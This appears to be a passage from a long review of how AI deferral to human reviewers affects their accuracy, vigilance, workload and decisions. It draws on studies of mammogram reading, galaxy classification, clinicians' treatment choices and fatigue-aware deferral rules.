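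Nobody told the study radiologists how many of the women had cancer. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists gradually realised the proportion was high and subconsciously became more inclined to recall women. Two of the three radiologists co-wrote the paper, so they may have had some idea of what to expect.

The decision point moved a long way, but on these figures that shift can't explain the whole difference between the original readers and the study radiologists. If the original readers had kept their d′ of 2.4 and relaxed their decision point until they caught 81% of the cancers, they would have recalled about 6% of the healthy women, or 23 out of 379, whereas the study radiologists recalled 124.

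Missing information probably explains some of the difference. The study radiologists had no earlier mammograms to compare and couldn't see the women's biopsy history, while the original readers knew about past biopsies and any symptoms the women had reported. The two groups were also made up of different people. The comparison favoured the original readers too, because their own recalls led to many of the diagnoses that later defined which women had cancer.

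The formula may also exaggerate the gap. It assumes that cancers vary in how suspicious they look about as much as healthy breasts do. If some of these cancers were practically invisible at screening, a reader who relaxed the decision point to catch more cancers would raise false alarms faster than the formula predicts. So the drop from 2.4 to 1.3 isn't good evidence that a rich queue makes radiologists worse at reading mammograms, though the study is much better evidence that they will recall more women, with and without cancer.

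The AI's advice moved the radiologists part of the way back toward their threshold in ordinary screening, which the developers' product was set to match. With the advice, they missed 39 cancers that they had found without it and found 16 that they had missed without it. A reviewer's threshold may therefore depend on what the software displays as well as on the mix of cases.

### When one class fills the queue

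Al-Bazzaz and colleagues acknowledge that 50% is a higher share of cancers than most triage systems' lists would contain. A deferral rule can also produce a queue in which nearly every case belongs to one class. Pesenti and colleagues studied how this happens and how it affects reviewers.

They first tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays. One method used only the AI's confidence, another compared that confidence with a prediction of human error, and the third trained the AI and the deferral rule together. The rare class was pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which made up 3.2% of the training images. At 90% coverage, the methods deferred about a tenth of all X-rays but 38% to 48% of those with a collapsed lung.

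This is roughly to be expected, since an AI trained on few examples of a class tends to be less sure about it. Collapsed lungs would still make up only about 12% to 16% of the queue if they were as rare in the test images as in the training images.

The researchers then created stronger imbalances in other datasets by removing training examples of one class. Among galaxy photographs, the class made rare in training rose from about half of the queue to about 90% under two of the methods, and to 67% under the method that predicted human error. Among posts labelled for hate speech, one class rose from roughly half of the queue to about 90% under all three methods.

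To find out how this affects people, Pesenti and colleagues asked 226 online participants to classify 150 galaxies each as smooth or non-smooth. They told the participants that an AI had deferred these images, but not how many were of each kind, and they gave no feedback. One group saw an even split, and the others saw 90% of one kind and 10% of the other. The images for all the groups came from the same pool, so the uneven queues weren't simply made of harder galaxies.

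| Mix in the queue | Smooth galaxies right | Non-smooth galaxies right | All answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% smooth, 50% non-smooth | 72% | about 78% | 75% |
| 90% smooth, 10% non-smooth | 62% | 86% | 65% |
| 10% smooth, 90% non-smooth | 79% | about 65% | 66% |

(The two approximate figures are worked out from the averages for each group.)

People did worse on whichever class was more common in their queue. This is the opposite of a prevalence effect, in which people make more mistakes on the rare class. Accuracy averaged equally over the two classes hardly changed, and there was no statistically significant overall difference between the groups. But because most images in an uneven queue belong to the common class, the overall share of correct answers fell by about ten percentage points.

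As in the research on rare targets, the participants' ability to tell the two kinds of galaxy apart changed little. Their d′ was about 1.4 with an even split, and 1.4 and 1.2 with the uneven splits. But the way they divided their answers did change. When 90% of the galaxies were smooth, people called only about 57% of them smooth. Answering "smooth" every time would have scored 90%.

Pesenti and colleagues suspect a *test-taker's effect*. Students often expect the right answers in a multiple-choice exam to be well spread, so a long run of the same answer makes them doubt themselves and change one. Participants who expected a balanced queue might likewise have started to call smooth galaxies non-smooth. One finding supports this explanation: the longer the run of identical answers before people in the uneven groups switched, the less likely the switch was to be right. There was no such decline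 with the even split.

The researchers describe this analysis as exploratory, and the pattern could arise even if people had no self-doubt and judged every galaxy independently. In a queue that is 90% smooth, a switch to "smooth" would then be right about 98% of the time and a switch to "non-smooth" only about 20%, because so few galaxies are non-smooth. Most long runs would be of "smooth" answers, so the switches that end them would mostly be to "non-smooth" and mostly wrong. The experiment clearly shows that the mix changed people's answers, but it provides much weaker evidence about why.

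The study also provides little evidence of how specialists would respond. The participants were lay people doing a ten-minute task with only a small bonus at stake. The researchers had removed poor-quality images and those on which earlier volunteers had disagreed most, so the queue was probably easier than a real one.

### Why feedback matters

An older set of experiments suggests another explanation for the galaxy results. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, showed people dots that ranged from blue to purple and asked whether each was blue. Partway through, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 10%. When people learned after every answer whether they were right, they became less willing to call a dot blue, as in the prevalence effect, but without feedback they became more willing.

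The researchers suggest that people respond to whatever they can keep track of. Without feedback, they can notice that they are saying "no" a lot and may say "yes" more often to compensate. With feedback, they can also see that most of their mistakes are now false alarms, so they say "yes" less. The galaxy participants had no feedback, and they too chose the rare class more often than they should have.

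This reversal is less reliable with medical images. When the 2025 study by Lyu and colleagues used pictures of white blood cells, people who received feedback again became more reluctant to report abnormal cells as such cells became rarer. Without feedback, neither novices nor laboratory professionals changed their decision point significantly. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online experiment with pictures of skin lesions, found a prevalence effect with feedback and at most a weak reversal without it.

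The blood cell study also included an increase in the share of abnormal cells, the direction of change that deferral would produce. Some participants first worked through a series with feedback in which abnormal cells became rare, then started a series without feedback in which half the cells were abnormal. Both professionals and novices stayed reluctant to report abnormal cells throughout the second series.

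A reviewer who moves from reviewing every case to reviewing only deferred ones might likewise keep approving cases as if errors were still rare. Al-Bazzaz's radiologists apparently did adjust without feedback, but half the cases on their list were cancers, and they discussed the flagged cases with each other.

Feedback can also be used to shift the decision point deliberately. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce the prevalence effect, including slowing people down and having them search in pairs, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. The only method that raised the detection of rare targets was adding occasional bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback. These bursts also raised false alarms.

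### What a richer queue improves

The most dependable benefit of a richer queue is that reviewers have fewer correct answers to overturn, as in the 100,000-case example. This holds even if they judge cases exactly as before. If software correctly clears 5,000 of the 9,900 healthy people in the group with 100 cancers, the more lenient reader still finds 84 cancers but recalls only about 780 healthy people instead of nearly 1,600. A screening programme could give up some of that reduction in false recalls by letting readers recall more people, and so catch more cancers.

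The real saving would be smaller, because software tends to clear the examinations that look least suspicious, and those seldom cause false alarms. In the data from Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues, clearing 47% of examinations removed only 27% of the benign lesions.

Whether reviewers would also catch more depends on how much the share of targets in the queue rises. Most of the experiments compare a condition where targets are rare with one where about half the images contain a target. Clearing the lower-scoring half of mammograms would raise the share with cancer only from 0.6% to about 1%. Evans and colleagues raised this share from 0.3% to 1% in their clinic and considered the increase too small to affect the prevalence effect. Risk triage at this level may therefore save a lot of reading without making radiologists noticeably more likely to spot a cancer. Uncertainty triage can produce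 a queue more like those in the experiments, but its cases are also harder, and most of the experiments kept difficulty the same.

### Telling reviewers the mix

Pesenti and colleagues propose telling reviewers that the deferred cases may be unevenly distributed, but they didn't test this. Other researchers have found that telling radiologists how many abnormal X-rays to expect changes how long they look. *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability* describes two studies in which 22 experienced radiologists read 30 chest X-rays, half of them abnormal. The radiologists spent 8 to 10 seconds on each normal image when told that 9 of the 30 were abnormal, and 17 to 18 seconds when told that 22 were.

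The extra time hasn't clearly made radiologists more accurate. Mallett, Fanshawe and colleagues report in *Do prevalence expectations affect patterns of visual search and decision-making* that in earlier eye-tracking studies of chest X-rays, radiologists looked for longer but their accuracy did not differ. Lyu and colleagues' 2025 paper describes a study by Littlefair and colleagues in which different expectations did not significantly change sensitivity but reduced specificity. The review *Visual Illusions in Radiology* mentions a study that found no link between higher expectations and false positives.

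These studies often gave radiologists a false figure, so they don't show how accurate information would affect judgement. In the galaxy study, a person with a d′ of 1.4 who knew that 90% of the images were smooth, and made the best use of that fact, would get about 91% of all answers right, compared with the participants' 65%. But this person would recognise only about 19% of the non-smooth galaxies, whereas the participants recognised 86%.

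Telling reviewers that one class is rare among the deferred cases would do more harm than good if that class were the one that mattered. Pesenti and colleagues imagine an airport scanner that mostly defers pointed but harmless objects. Telling the screener that nearly everything in the queue is harmless would prevent many needless bag searches, but would also make the screener more likely to let a knife through.

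## Whether fewer, harder cases keep reviewers alert

Under selective deferral, reviewers see fewer cases, but those cases are harder and more likely to contain AI errors. Reviewers also decide each case themselves instead of confirming an answer. Supporters expect these changes to fix underload. Research on attention partly supports this, but it also suggests that reviewing only hard cases all day can itself cause lapses.

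### The decline during long watches

During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth noticed that radar operators detected less after long periods of monitoring, according to *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*. His laboratory studies found the same decline with both sights and sounds, and it was robust after the first half hour. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, review the 75 years of research that followed. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, while urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. In a later experiment, a 30-second interruption every five minutes also reduced it markedly. An employer can therefore address part of the problem without changing which cases reviewers see.

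Alertness typically declines within the first 20 to 35 minutes of a task, with half of the decline in the first 15, according to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*. The decline comes earlier in more difficult tasks, so removing the easy cases may make reviewers lose alertness sooner.

People may detect fewer signals because they demand more evidence before saying yes, get worse at telling signals from non-signals (lower discriminability), or stop looking for a while. Klein and Feltmate report good evidence that people do demand more evidence, but researchers disagree about whether discriminability falls too. A meta-analysis of 138 experimental conditions by See and colleagues found that it usually did. Critics reply that people in many of these tasks raise almost no false alarms from the start. If they then demand more evidence, they detect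 fewer signals but can hardly raise fewer false alarms, so d′, the measure of discriminability, falls even if discriminability hasn't. When researchers reanalysed one large dataset with a different method, lapses of attention explained an apparent loss of discriminability.

Deferral should help more when reviewers miss errors because they have come to need stronger evidence before flagging one than when they miss errors because their attention lapses. A reviewer who keeps finding errors has a reason to keep expecting them, but may still look at a case without taking it in.

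The best evidence for this benefit comes from a 1969 experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun. People saw a row of six discs every two seconds and had to report any row in which one disc was slightly larger. The share of rows with a larger disc varied from 2% to 36%. When such rows were common, people reported more of them but also raised more false alarms. Over time, people became more reluctant to report anything, especially when such rows were rare, but they did not get worse at telling them apart from the other rows.

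One explanation is that people first overestimate how common the signals are, then report them less often as they learn the true rate. An analysis of 30 published studies strongly supported this idea. If it also holds for AI errors, a reviewer whose queue contains 7% errors, as in the earlier worked example, would need to lower their estimate less than one who checks every case and finds errors in 1%.

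### Errors per case and errors per hour

Deferral raises the share of reviewed cases that contain errors, but reviewers may still see fewer errors per hour. In the worked example, deferral cuts the number of errors they see from 1,000 to 700. If the same staff spend the same total time on a tenth of the cases, they see 30% fewer errors per hour. They would see more errors per hour only if the organisation cut reviewing hours by more than 30%.

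Baddeley and Colquhoun's experiment doesn't show whether attention depends on the share of cases that are targets or on the number of targets per hour. The rows appeared at a fixed pace, so a larger share of targets also meant more targets per hour. If attention depends on how often a reviewer finds a target, the extra time that harder cases take would reduce the benefit of a queue with a larger share of targets.

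The slower pace may itself help reviewers stay alert. In an experiment by the psychologist Raja Parasuraman, people listened to either 15 or 30 sounds a minute. Their ability to tell the sounds apart declined over time only when the sounds came at the faster pace and people had to compare each one with a remembered standard. See and colleagues also found that a faster pace predicted a larger decline in some kinds of task, though not all. But even at Parasuraman's slower pace, people heard a sound every four seconds, so these results are weak evidence about cases that take several minutes each.

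### Watching reliable automation

Some experiments have directly studied people watching for a machine's failures, as reviewers of AI output do. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people operated a simple flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They did a manual tracking task and managed fuel while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they also had to notice any malfunction the routine missed.

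The routine's reliability was constant for some participants, either high or low, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people were substantially worse at detecting the routine's failures when its reliability was constant. Parasuraman and colleagues called this complacency.

The experiment compared automation of constant reliability with automation whose reliability changed, and the constant conditions included a routine that stayed unreliable. A queue with a steady 7% of AI errors might therefore make reviewers complacent too, although the result is often taken to mean that people stop checking automation that seldom fails.

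The study also found that when people only had to monitor, they detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. They had the least work, so underload can't explain why the busier participants missed failures. Competing tasks are a better explanation, at least for half-hour sessions. A doctor who checks AI answers between patients also has competing tasks, and deferral could help by leaving fewer answers to check, though a full-time reviewer would benefit less from this.

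Later research is mixed on how extremely reliable automation affects the people overseeing it. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* notes that operators of systems that fail once in 10 million hours tend to underestimate the chance of an error and trust the system too much. But *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* found that people's minds wandered to the same extent however reliable the automation was. If so, a queue with more errors may make reviewers more suspicious without making them more attentive.

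Deferral may also help by requiring reviewers to supply the diagnosis themselves, so they must at least look at the scan instead of approving an answer without reading the case. This is plausible, but the flight simulation did not test it, because everyone in it monitored the automation. It also applies only if the system withholds its own answer. If a deferred case arrives with the AI's suggestion and an "approve" button, the reviewer can still confirm without reading.

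### Monotony or mental load

The case for deferral assumes that reviewers lose attention because they have too little to do. *A Resource-Control Account of Sustained Attention* describes this explanation, in which monotony leaves people increasingly preoccupied with their own thoughts, and its main rival, in which the task uses up the mental resources people need to perform it.

Head and Helton (2014), in *Sustained attention failures are primarily due to sustained cognitive load*, defend the rival account, that these failures come mainly from mental load rather than monotony. They used a version of the Sustained Attention to Response Task, in which people usually press a key for every digit except one. People often go too fast and press when they shouldn't, so errors may reflect haste instead of inattention. Head and Helton greatly reduced this problem by making the targets appear in unpredictable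 places. In their first study, 23 people did the task four times over four weeks and answered questions about their thoughts. Their second study examined mental load.

Grier (2003) describes vigilance tasks, which can look idle from outside, as demanding and stressful. Over a session, people report worse moods and more restlessness, fatigue, sleepiness and headaches. On this view, a reviewer who checks thousands of correct answers is tired as well as bored.

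If constant checking tires reviewers, as the load account holds, deferral should help by giving them less of it. But if they spend the same hours on only hard cases, the load account predicts more lapses, while the monotony account predicts fewer.

Both accounts may be partly right, because people can lose attention in different ways. Buckley (2016) compared a simple tracking task with a dual task. The dual task's higher mental load made lapses of attention more likely, while the simple task made people more likely to fall asleep for a moment. Removing the routine cases might therefore make reviewers less likely to fall asleep briefly but more likely to have lapses of attention. Klein and Feltmate also conclude that no single theory explains the decline, and that several causes often operate at once.

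These experiments do not show that a shortage of errors is the main cause of inattention. People are more willing to report signals when they occur more often, but time on task, competing work and mental load also cause misses, and deferral can increase that load.

### How much work remains

Reviewers can still have most of their work left after a large fall in the number of cases. Suppose ten reviewers check 1,000 cases a day, of which 600 are easy and take one minute each, and 400 are hard and take six minutes each. The average is three minutes per case, and each reviewer works five hours a day.

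If the AI keeps all the easy cases, the number of cases sent to reviewers falls by 60% and the average time per case doubles from three minutes to six. Total review time therefore falls by only 20% (0.4 × 2 = 0.8). Reviewers are working at the same speed as before, since the hard cases always took six minutes. If they did slow down, perhaps because they now expected more errors, the saving would disappear once they took 7.5 minutes per case.

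The effect on each reviewer depends on how the organisation uses the time it saves. In the last column below, a minute on an easy case counts as one unit of effort and a minute on a hard case counts as two.

| Arrangement | Reviewers | Cases each | Hours each | Effort each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | 10 | 60 easy, 40 hard | 5 | 540 |
| Deferral, same staff | 10 | 40 hard | 4 | 480 |
| Deferral, same hours each | 8 | 50 hard | 5 | 600 |
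| Deferral, staff cut by 60% | 4 | 100 hard | 10 | 1,200 |

If a manager cuts staff in proportion to the number of cases, everyone's working day doubles. Even if eight reviewers work the same hours as before, each puts in 11% more effort and loses the easy cases that used to come between the hard ones. Easy cases may work as short rests, but the research on interruptions tested breaks from the task, not easier versions of it.

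Neither the attention experiments nor the 2026 papers on deferral described below measured fatigue or burnout among specialists left with only complex cases. The closest evidence is about specialists doing ordinary work or taking tests. Zhang and colleagues cite a 1997 study of mammogram reading in which the share of cases that radiologists correctly recalled fell from 78% to 66% over 100 continuous readings. Mou and colleagues cite a workshop with 197 radiologists in which specificity was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. They also describe a study of trainee radiologists whose performance declined over each working day, partly recovered after midday breaks, and recovered less towards the end of the week.

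These declines are large enough to matter, but not all of them match the laboratory pattern. Lower specificity means more false alarms, whereas people in long laboratory monitoring tasks usually raise fewer. The studies also didn't test whether performance declines faster with hard cases alone than with a normal mixture. A hospital would need to know that before it removed the easy cases.

### Deferral rules for tired reviewers

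Some recent deferral rules try to prevent overload by accounting for the reviewer's condition. FALCON, a rule that Zhang and colleagues propose, counts the cases a reviewer has decided in the session. Cases the AI keeps add nothing to the count. The reviewer's accuracy rises briefly during a warm-up and then falls along an S-shaped curve to a minimum.

One example curve starts with the reviewer at 90% accuracy. In a session of 100 cases, accuracy would peak at about 100% after five deferred cases, fall to 85% after about 38, and level off near 70%. After about 54, the reviewer would be no more reliable than an AI with a 75% chance of being right. FALCON learns by trial and error to maximize correct final decisions while keeping the number of deferred cases between a lower and an upper limit. It can therefore defer a hard case while the reviewer is fresh and leave an equally hard one to the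 AI later in the session.

The researchers compared FALCON with four other methods on a set of photographs and averaged accuracy over all levels of coverage. When the simulated reviewers stayed above 80% accuracy, FALCON scored 79.6% and the next best method 78.8%. When the reviewers fell from above 90% to below 50% within 80 steps, FALCON scored 72.4% and the next best method 67.4%. With a slower decline, the scores were 76.9% and 73.1%. Most of the advantage therefore depends on reviewers getting tired, which the researchers assumed rather than observed.

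FALCON again beat its rivals in a test based on the decline measured in the 1997 mammogram study. But the test used simulated answers about images of colon tissue, so it doesn't show how a radiologist would respond to FALCON's queue.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their reviewers are simulated and that hard cases probably tire people more than easy ones, but their model treats every deferred case as equally tiring. This matters for selective deferral because the queue consists largely of hard cases. The model also leaves out underload. A simulated reviewer who receives nothing for an hour neither gets bored nor recovers, and judges the next case as accurately as before.

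Mou and colleagues' system learns how a reviewer's accuracy usually changes during a session, rather than assuming a particular fatigue curve, and also tracks whether recent answers were right. They tested it on simulated reviewers built from the records of three people who had labelled photographs. With the simulated reviewer who showed the largest gain, the system got 93.7% of final decisions right, compared with 90.4% for a deferral rule that ignored time. The gains for the other two were 2.2 and 0.9 percentage points.

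The researchers then replaced the simulated answers with these three people's real answers and found similar gains of 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points. The smallest gain could be due to chance, since each person had given only 200 answers. This is better evidence than simulation alone because it includes real mistakes on real images. But the three people had labelled a fixed series of photographs, so their answers can't show how deferral would have affected their attention.

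Mou and colleagues also tested the system on chest X-rays, with simulated reviewers whose accuracy followed the pattern of the trainee radiologists. They exaggerated the changes in accuracy to make the differences between methods easier to see, so the gains in that test are weak evidence of how much a hospital would benefit.

### Queues that put a price on waiting

Reviewers can also be overloaded because too many cases arrive at once. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, treat the reviewers as a queue in which each new case delays the ones behind it. Their rule defers a case when

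expected cost of an AI error ≥ cost of the review + cost of the extra delay

The cost of delay grows with the backlog, so when reviewers are busy, the AI decides riskier cases itself. Suppose the AI gives each case a risk score s between 0 and 1, the expected cost of an error is 50 × s², and a review costs 2. If delay costs nothing, the AI defers every case with a score of at least 0.2. If deferring one more case would add 6 in delay costs, it defers only cases that score at least 0.4.

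The rule also lowers its thresholds when the AI becomes less reliable, for example because the cases have changed since its training. If the expected cost of an error doubles to 100 × s² and the costs of delay stay the same, the two thresholds drop to about 0.14 and 0.28. In practice, the AI's decline also sends more cases to the queue, which raises the costs of delay. Wang and Rachev prove that the threshold still drops if the added risk of error outweighs this effect.

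In their simulation of content moderation, this rule cut total costs by 55% compared with a fixed threshold. Most of the saving came from responding to the backlog. A rule that did this but ignored changes in the AI's reliability had an average cost of 27.0, compared with 26.1 for the full rule and 58.4 for the fixed threshold. The fixed threshold was a weak baseline, though. It left an average of only 0.22 cases waiting or under review, so the five simulated reviewers must have been idle at least 95% of the time.

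Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, apply a similar rule to a chatbot that can pass questions to experts. In their experiments, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 per round for each waiting question. An expert finishes a question in 35% of rounds. Without the waiting penalty, the system would defer any answer with less than a 75% chance of being right. With it, their formula gives a threshold of at most about 69% when the queue is empty, and lower as the queue grows.

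Both papers assume that reviewers are always right and never tire, so their results cover delay but not attention. Wang and Rachev suggest fatigue as a topic for future work, and Saketos and colleagues suggest allowing harder questions to take longer.

Rules that respond to fatigue or congestion protect reviewers by letting the AI keep more cases. That makes sense when a tired reviewer would do worse than the AI, or when delay is more harmful than the likely error. But each extra case the AI keeps may contain an error that nobody will see, and whether a person reads a patient's scan may depend on how many patients came earlier that morning. Wang and Rachev also prove that no threshold can solve a severe staff shortage. If the cases that people must review for safety arrive faster than staff can handle them, either the queue grows without limit or the system breaks its safety standard.

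### When the AI defers almost nothing

Underload can return as the AI improves. Suppose the AI in the worked example gets only 100 of its 100,000 cases wrong, instead of 1,000, and still defers 70% of its errors. If it defers 10,000 cases as before, 70 of them, or 0.7%, contain an AI error. That is lower than the 1% error rate reviewers faced when they checked every case from the original AI. To bring the share back to 7%, the system would have to defer only 1,000 cases, and the same staff would have a tenth of the work.

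FALCON's lower limit on deferred cases could keep these reviewers busy, although Zhang and colleagues use it to control coverage, not to prevent boredom. The AI would have been right about most of the extra cases, so reviewers would have enough to do but hardly any errors to find, which is the problem deferral was supposed to solve.

The system alerts idle reviewers to the next deferred case, so they don't have to search for it, but waiting still affects them. In the Psychomotor Vigilance Task, people press a key whenever a timer starts. Klein and Feltmate report that in a newer test with a similar component, people responded more slowly and had more long delays as the session went on. A half-second delay makes no difference to someone reading mammograms, but it could be dangerous for a driver who has to take over from an autopilot.

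An organisation could give idle reviewers other work. In the flight simulation, competing tasks led people to miss failures, but they had to notice the failures for themselves. A clear alert should reduce that risk, though the reviewer must still put the other work aside and give the case full attention.

A system that rarely defers also collects little data on its reviewers. Mou and colleagues point out that if their system stops sending cases to a tired reviewer, it can't detect when that person has recovered. They suggest deferring a case now and then to check. Saketos and colleagues' system has a similar problem with the AI's reliability, because only an expert's review shows whether an answer was right. The system therefore treats the AI as unreliable until enough reviews show otherwise, which means more work for the experts at the start.

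If cases can wait, reviewers could save them and read them together in a short session, with breaks. A screening programme might be able to do this with a few dozen scans a week. But a driver can't postpone a handover from an autopilot, and has to be ready for it after hours without incident.

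## How people decide once told that the AI has deferred

Reviewers usually know when they open a deferred case that the AI declined to decide it. Most deferral methods don't account for this, but three experiments have tested how this knowledge affects people's decisions. A notice that the AI had deferred helped people find animals in photographs, but made no measurable difference to people sorting distorted pictures. Clinicians who saw such a notice left more patients without a treatment they needed.

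### What a deferral can mean

The simplest interpretation of a deferral is that the case is hard, and this is often true. In the wildlife experiment described below, the AI was correct on 97.8% of the photographs it kept, but would have been correct on only 57.7% of those it deferred. A reviewer who expects a hard case may look more closely.

Reviewers may also conclude that the AI looked for a problem and found nothing clear, which can badly mislead them. Under uncertainty triage, a deferral may mean that the patient has at least a 30% chance of disease, even if only 1% of all patients have it. A reviewer who takes the deferral as a sign of health will lower their estimate when they should raise it. The same mistake is possible under risk triage, where the software defers exactly the patients it can't clear.

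A deferral also makes the reviewer solely responsible for the decision. *Human-AI Collaboration* (Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues, 2023) cites workplace research in which employees felt more responsible for results when a manager delegated work to them. This responsibility could make a reviewer more careful, or just more reluctant to act. None of the three experiments separated this effect from the other two.

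### Looking for animals in deferred photographs

Camera traps are wildlife cameras triggered by movement, and roughly seven in ten of their pictures contain no animal. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, built a system that sorts pictures from the Serengeti into "animal" and "no animal" and defers about 1% of them. They then asked 198 online participants to judge 80 deferred pictures each. Each participant saw 20 pictures with a note that the AI had deferred, 20 with the AI's prediction, 20 with both and 20 with neither.

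| Share of answers right | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| Deferral not mentioned | 58.4% | about 56.5% |
| Deferral mentioned | 61.9% | about 59% |

(The figures in the last column are worked out from averages in the paper.)

The researchers chose pictures so that the AI was right about exactly half, the same score as guessing. People scored highest when they were told that the AI had deferred but weren't shown its prediction. Leaving out the deferral message or showing the prediction lowered their scores.

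The harm from predictions is an example of *anchoring*, in which people stay too close to a suggestion they have seen. When the screen showed only a wrong prediction, participants got 41.9% of answers right, which is worse than guessing. A wrong prediction lowered their accuracy by 8.7 percentage points compared with seeing no message, and a right one raised it by 5.1.

Bondi and colleagues explain this difference by noting that people and the AI tended to struggle with the same pictures. Without any message, participants already agreed with the AI on about 70% of the pictures it got right but only 45% of those it got wrong, so a wrong prediction could change more people's answers than a right one. The prediction also had more influence on people who were unsure of their own answer, and a deferral rule selects the cases where people are likely to be unsure.

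The participants didn't know that the AI had deferred every picture, so a prediction shown without the deferral notice looked like any other answer from the AI. With the notice added, wrong predictions no longer pushed people's accuracy below chance.

The reason the notice helped is less clear. The researchers think people inferred that the pictures were difficult and concentrated harder, but the survey didn't record how long people looked at them. The researchers also don't expect the exact pattern to hold for other datasets or for more expert users. Two specialists who worked with the Serengeti pictures took the same survey. The notice helped both, but the other effects differed.

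### Clinicians and partly withheld predictions

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, reports a larger test with 259 clinicians in nine US states. The clinicians received descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, which has three common causes: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Each has its own treatment, and a patient can have any combination of the three, so every patient required three separate decisions.

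Each clinician handled three patients without AI and then six with it. For 125 of the clinicians, the screen showed the AI's score for all three conditions. For the other 134, the screen replaced the unreliable scores with a message that the model "defers to you" and showed the rest. A clinician in this second group might see a high score for heart failure and a deferral for pneumonia in the same patient.

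The table covers only the conditions with unreliable scores. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| | No AI | Unreliable predictions shown | Unreliable predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions right | 62% (47–75) | 50% (36–65) | 55% (40–69) |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% (22–42) | 41% (31–53) | 42% (31–53) |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% (18–67) | 55% (28–79) | 41% (19–68) |
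| Diagnoses right | 63% (49–76) | 53% (39–67) | 62% (47–74) |
| Diagnoses missed | 39% (30–48) | 44% (35–54) | 46% (37–56) |
| Conditions diagnosed in error | 28% (14–47) | 44% (25–65) | 21% (10–39) |

(Each figure comes from its own statistical model, so the rows don't add up exactly. An earlier analysis of the same data put diagnostic accuracy at 66%, 56% and 64%.)

Withholding the bad predictions eliminated the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra missed treatments. Compared with no AI, missed treatments rose by 35%, from 31% to 42%. Missed diagnoses rose by 18%, from 39% to 46%, though that increase could be due to chance. Jabbour and colleagues point out that in acute respiratory failure, failing to treat may do more harm than treating unnecessarily.

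In signal detection terms, clinicians making diagnoses were about as good at telling sick patients from healthy ones with deferral as without AI (d′ was about 0.9 in both cases), but they wanted more evidence before diagnosing a condition (the decision point moved from about 0.15 to 0.35). Radiologists reading lists rich in cancers shifted the other way, towards needing less evidence. For treatment decisions, d′ fell from about 0.75 to 0.4, which suggests poorer judgement rather than more caution. The intervals are too wide to tell which of the two, more caution or poorer judgement, better describes the change.

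The researchers suggest that clinicians took the deferral to mean that the condition was absent. All the clinicians in that group had first ticked a box confirming that the AI "may or may not believe" the patient had the condition, but they may not have kept this in mind. Or the conditions still on display may have come to mind more easily. A doctor who has already seen a high score for heart failure has an explanation for the patient's breathlessness, and may not look hard for pneumonia. Clinicians also rated these patients as slightly more difficult, at 1.27 on a four-point scale compared with 1.17 without AI.

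Experience with decision support tools may affect how clinicians respond to deferral. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points under deferral among the 181 clinicians who had never used such a tool in their practice, compared with 2 points among the 78 who had. The researchers didn't test whether that difference was statistically significant, and the experienced group was also older and included more physicians.

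### How far the clinical result can be trusted

The intervals are wide partly because the patients varied and only 23 of them had unreliable predictions. Clinicians judged patients from the same pool in all three settings, so the differences between settings are more certain than the percentages themselves. But the survey always began with the patients judged without AI, so the effect of the AI can't be separated from any effect of fatigue or practice.

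The deferrals were also unrealistically accurate. The researchers picked them by hand, using the known diagnoses. They withheld every wrong prediction and enough correct ones that 11% of the withheld predictions were correct. A real deferral rule would let some confident errors through and probably withhold many more correct predictions. The experiment therefore shows how clinicians respond to the message when the AI defers almost perfectly.

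Because nearly all the withheld predictions were wrong, a clinician who decided correctly on one of these conditions had almost always avoided an AI error. The earlier comparison therefore gives estimated catch rates of about 55% with deferral and 50% when clinicians saw every prediction. If a hospital let the AI decide everything else alone, its deferral rule would have to send clinicians about 91% of the AI's errors (0.50 ÷ 0.55) for them to catch as many as they would with full review.

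The comparison leaves out cases where the AI is right but people reach the wrong answer after seeing its prediction. These cases count in favour of deferral. On the other conditions, clinicians who saw every prediction made the right treatment decision 81% of the time, while the AI alone would have been right 91% of the time.

### When the AI delegates what people do well

In Hemmer's experiment, 196 online participants sorted distorted photographs of everyday objects into 16 categories. Following the approach of Raghu and colleagues, the AI delegated the pictures that people seemed more likely than the AI to classify correctly. One group learned that an AI was passing pictures on to them and also saw five pictures it had already labelled. A second group received delegated pictures without knowing that an AI had delegated them. A third group received a random selection of pictures.

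| | Accuracy | Belief in own ability (out of 7) | Satisfaction (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated pictures, informed | 84.5% | 5.29 | 3.65 |
| Delegated pictures, not informed | 83.7% | 5.37 | 3.62 |
| Random pictures | 67.1% | 4.63 | 3.35 |

The AI would have labelled only 60% of the delegated pictures correctly. When people labelled those and the AI labelled the rest, 80.0% of all labels were correct, compared with 75.8% for the AI alone.

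The rule picked pictures that people find easy, while the comparison group got an ordinary mixture, so the gain of about 17 points doesn't mean that delegation made people better at the task. The effect of knowing about the delegation is the difference between the two delegated groups, which was 0.8 points and not statistically significant.

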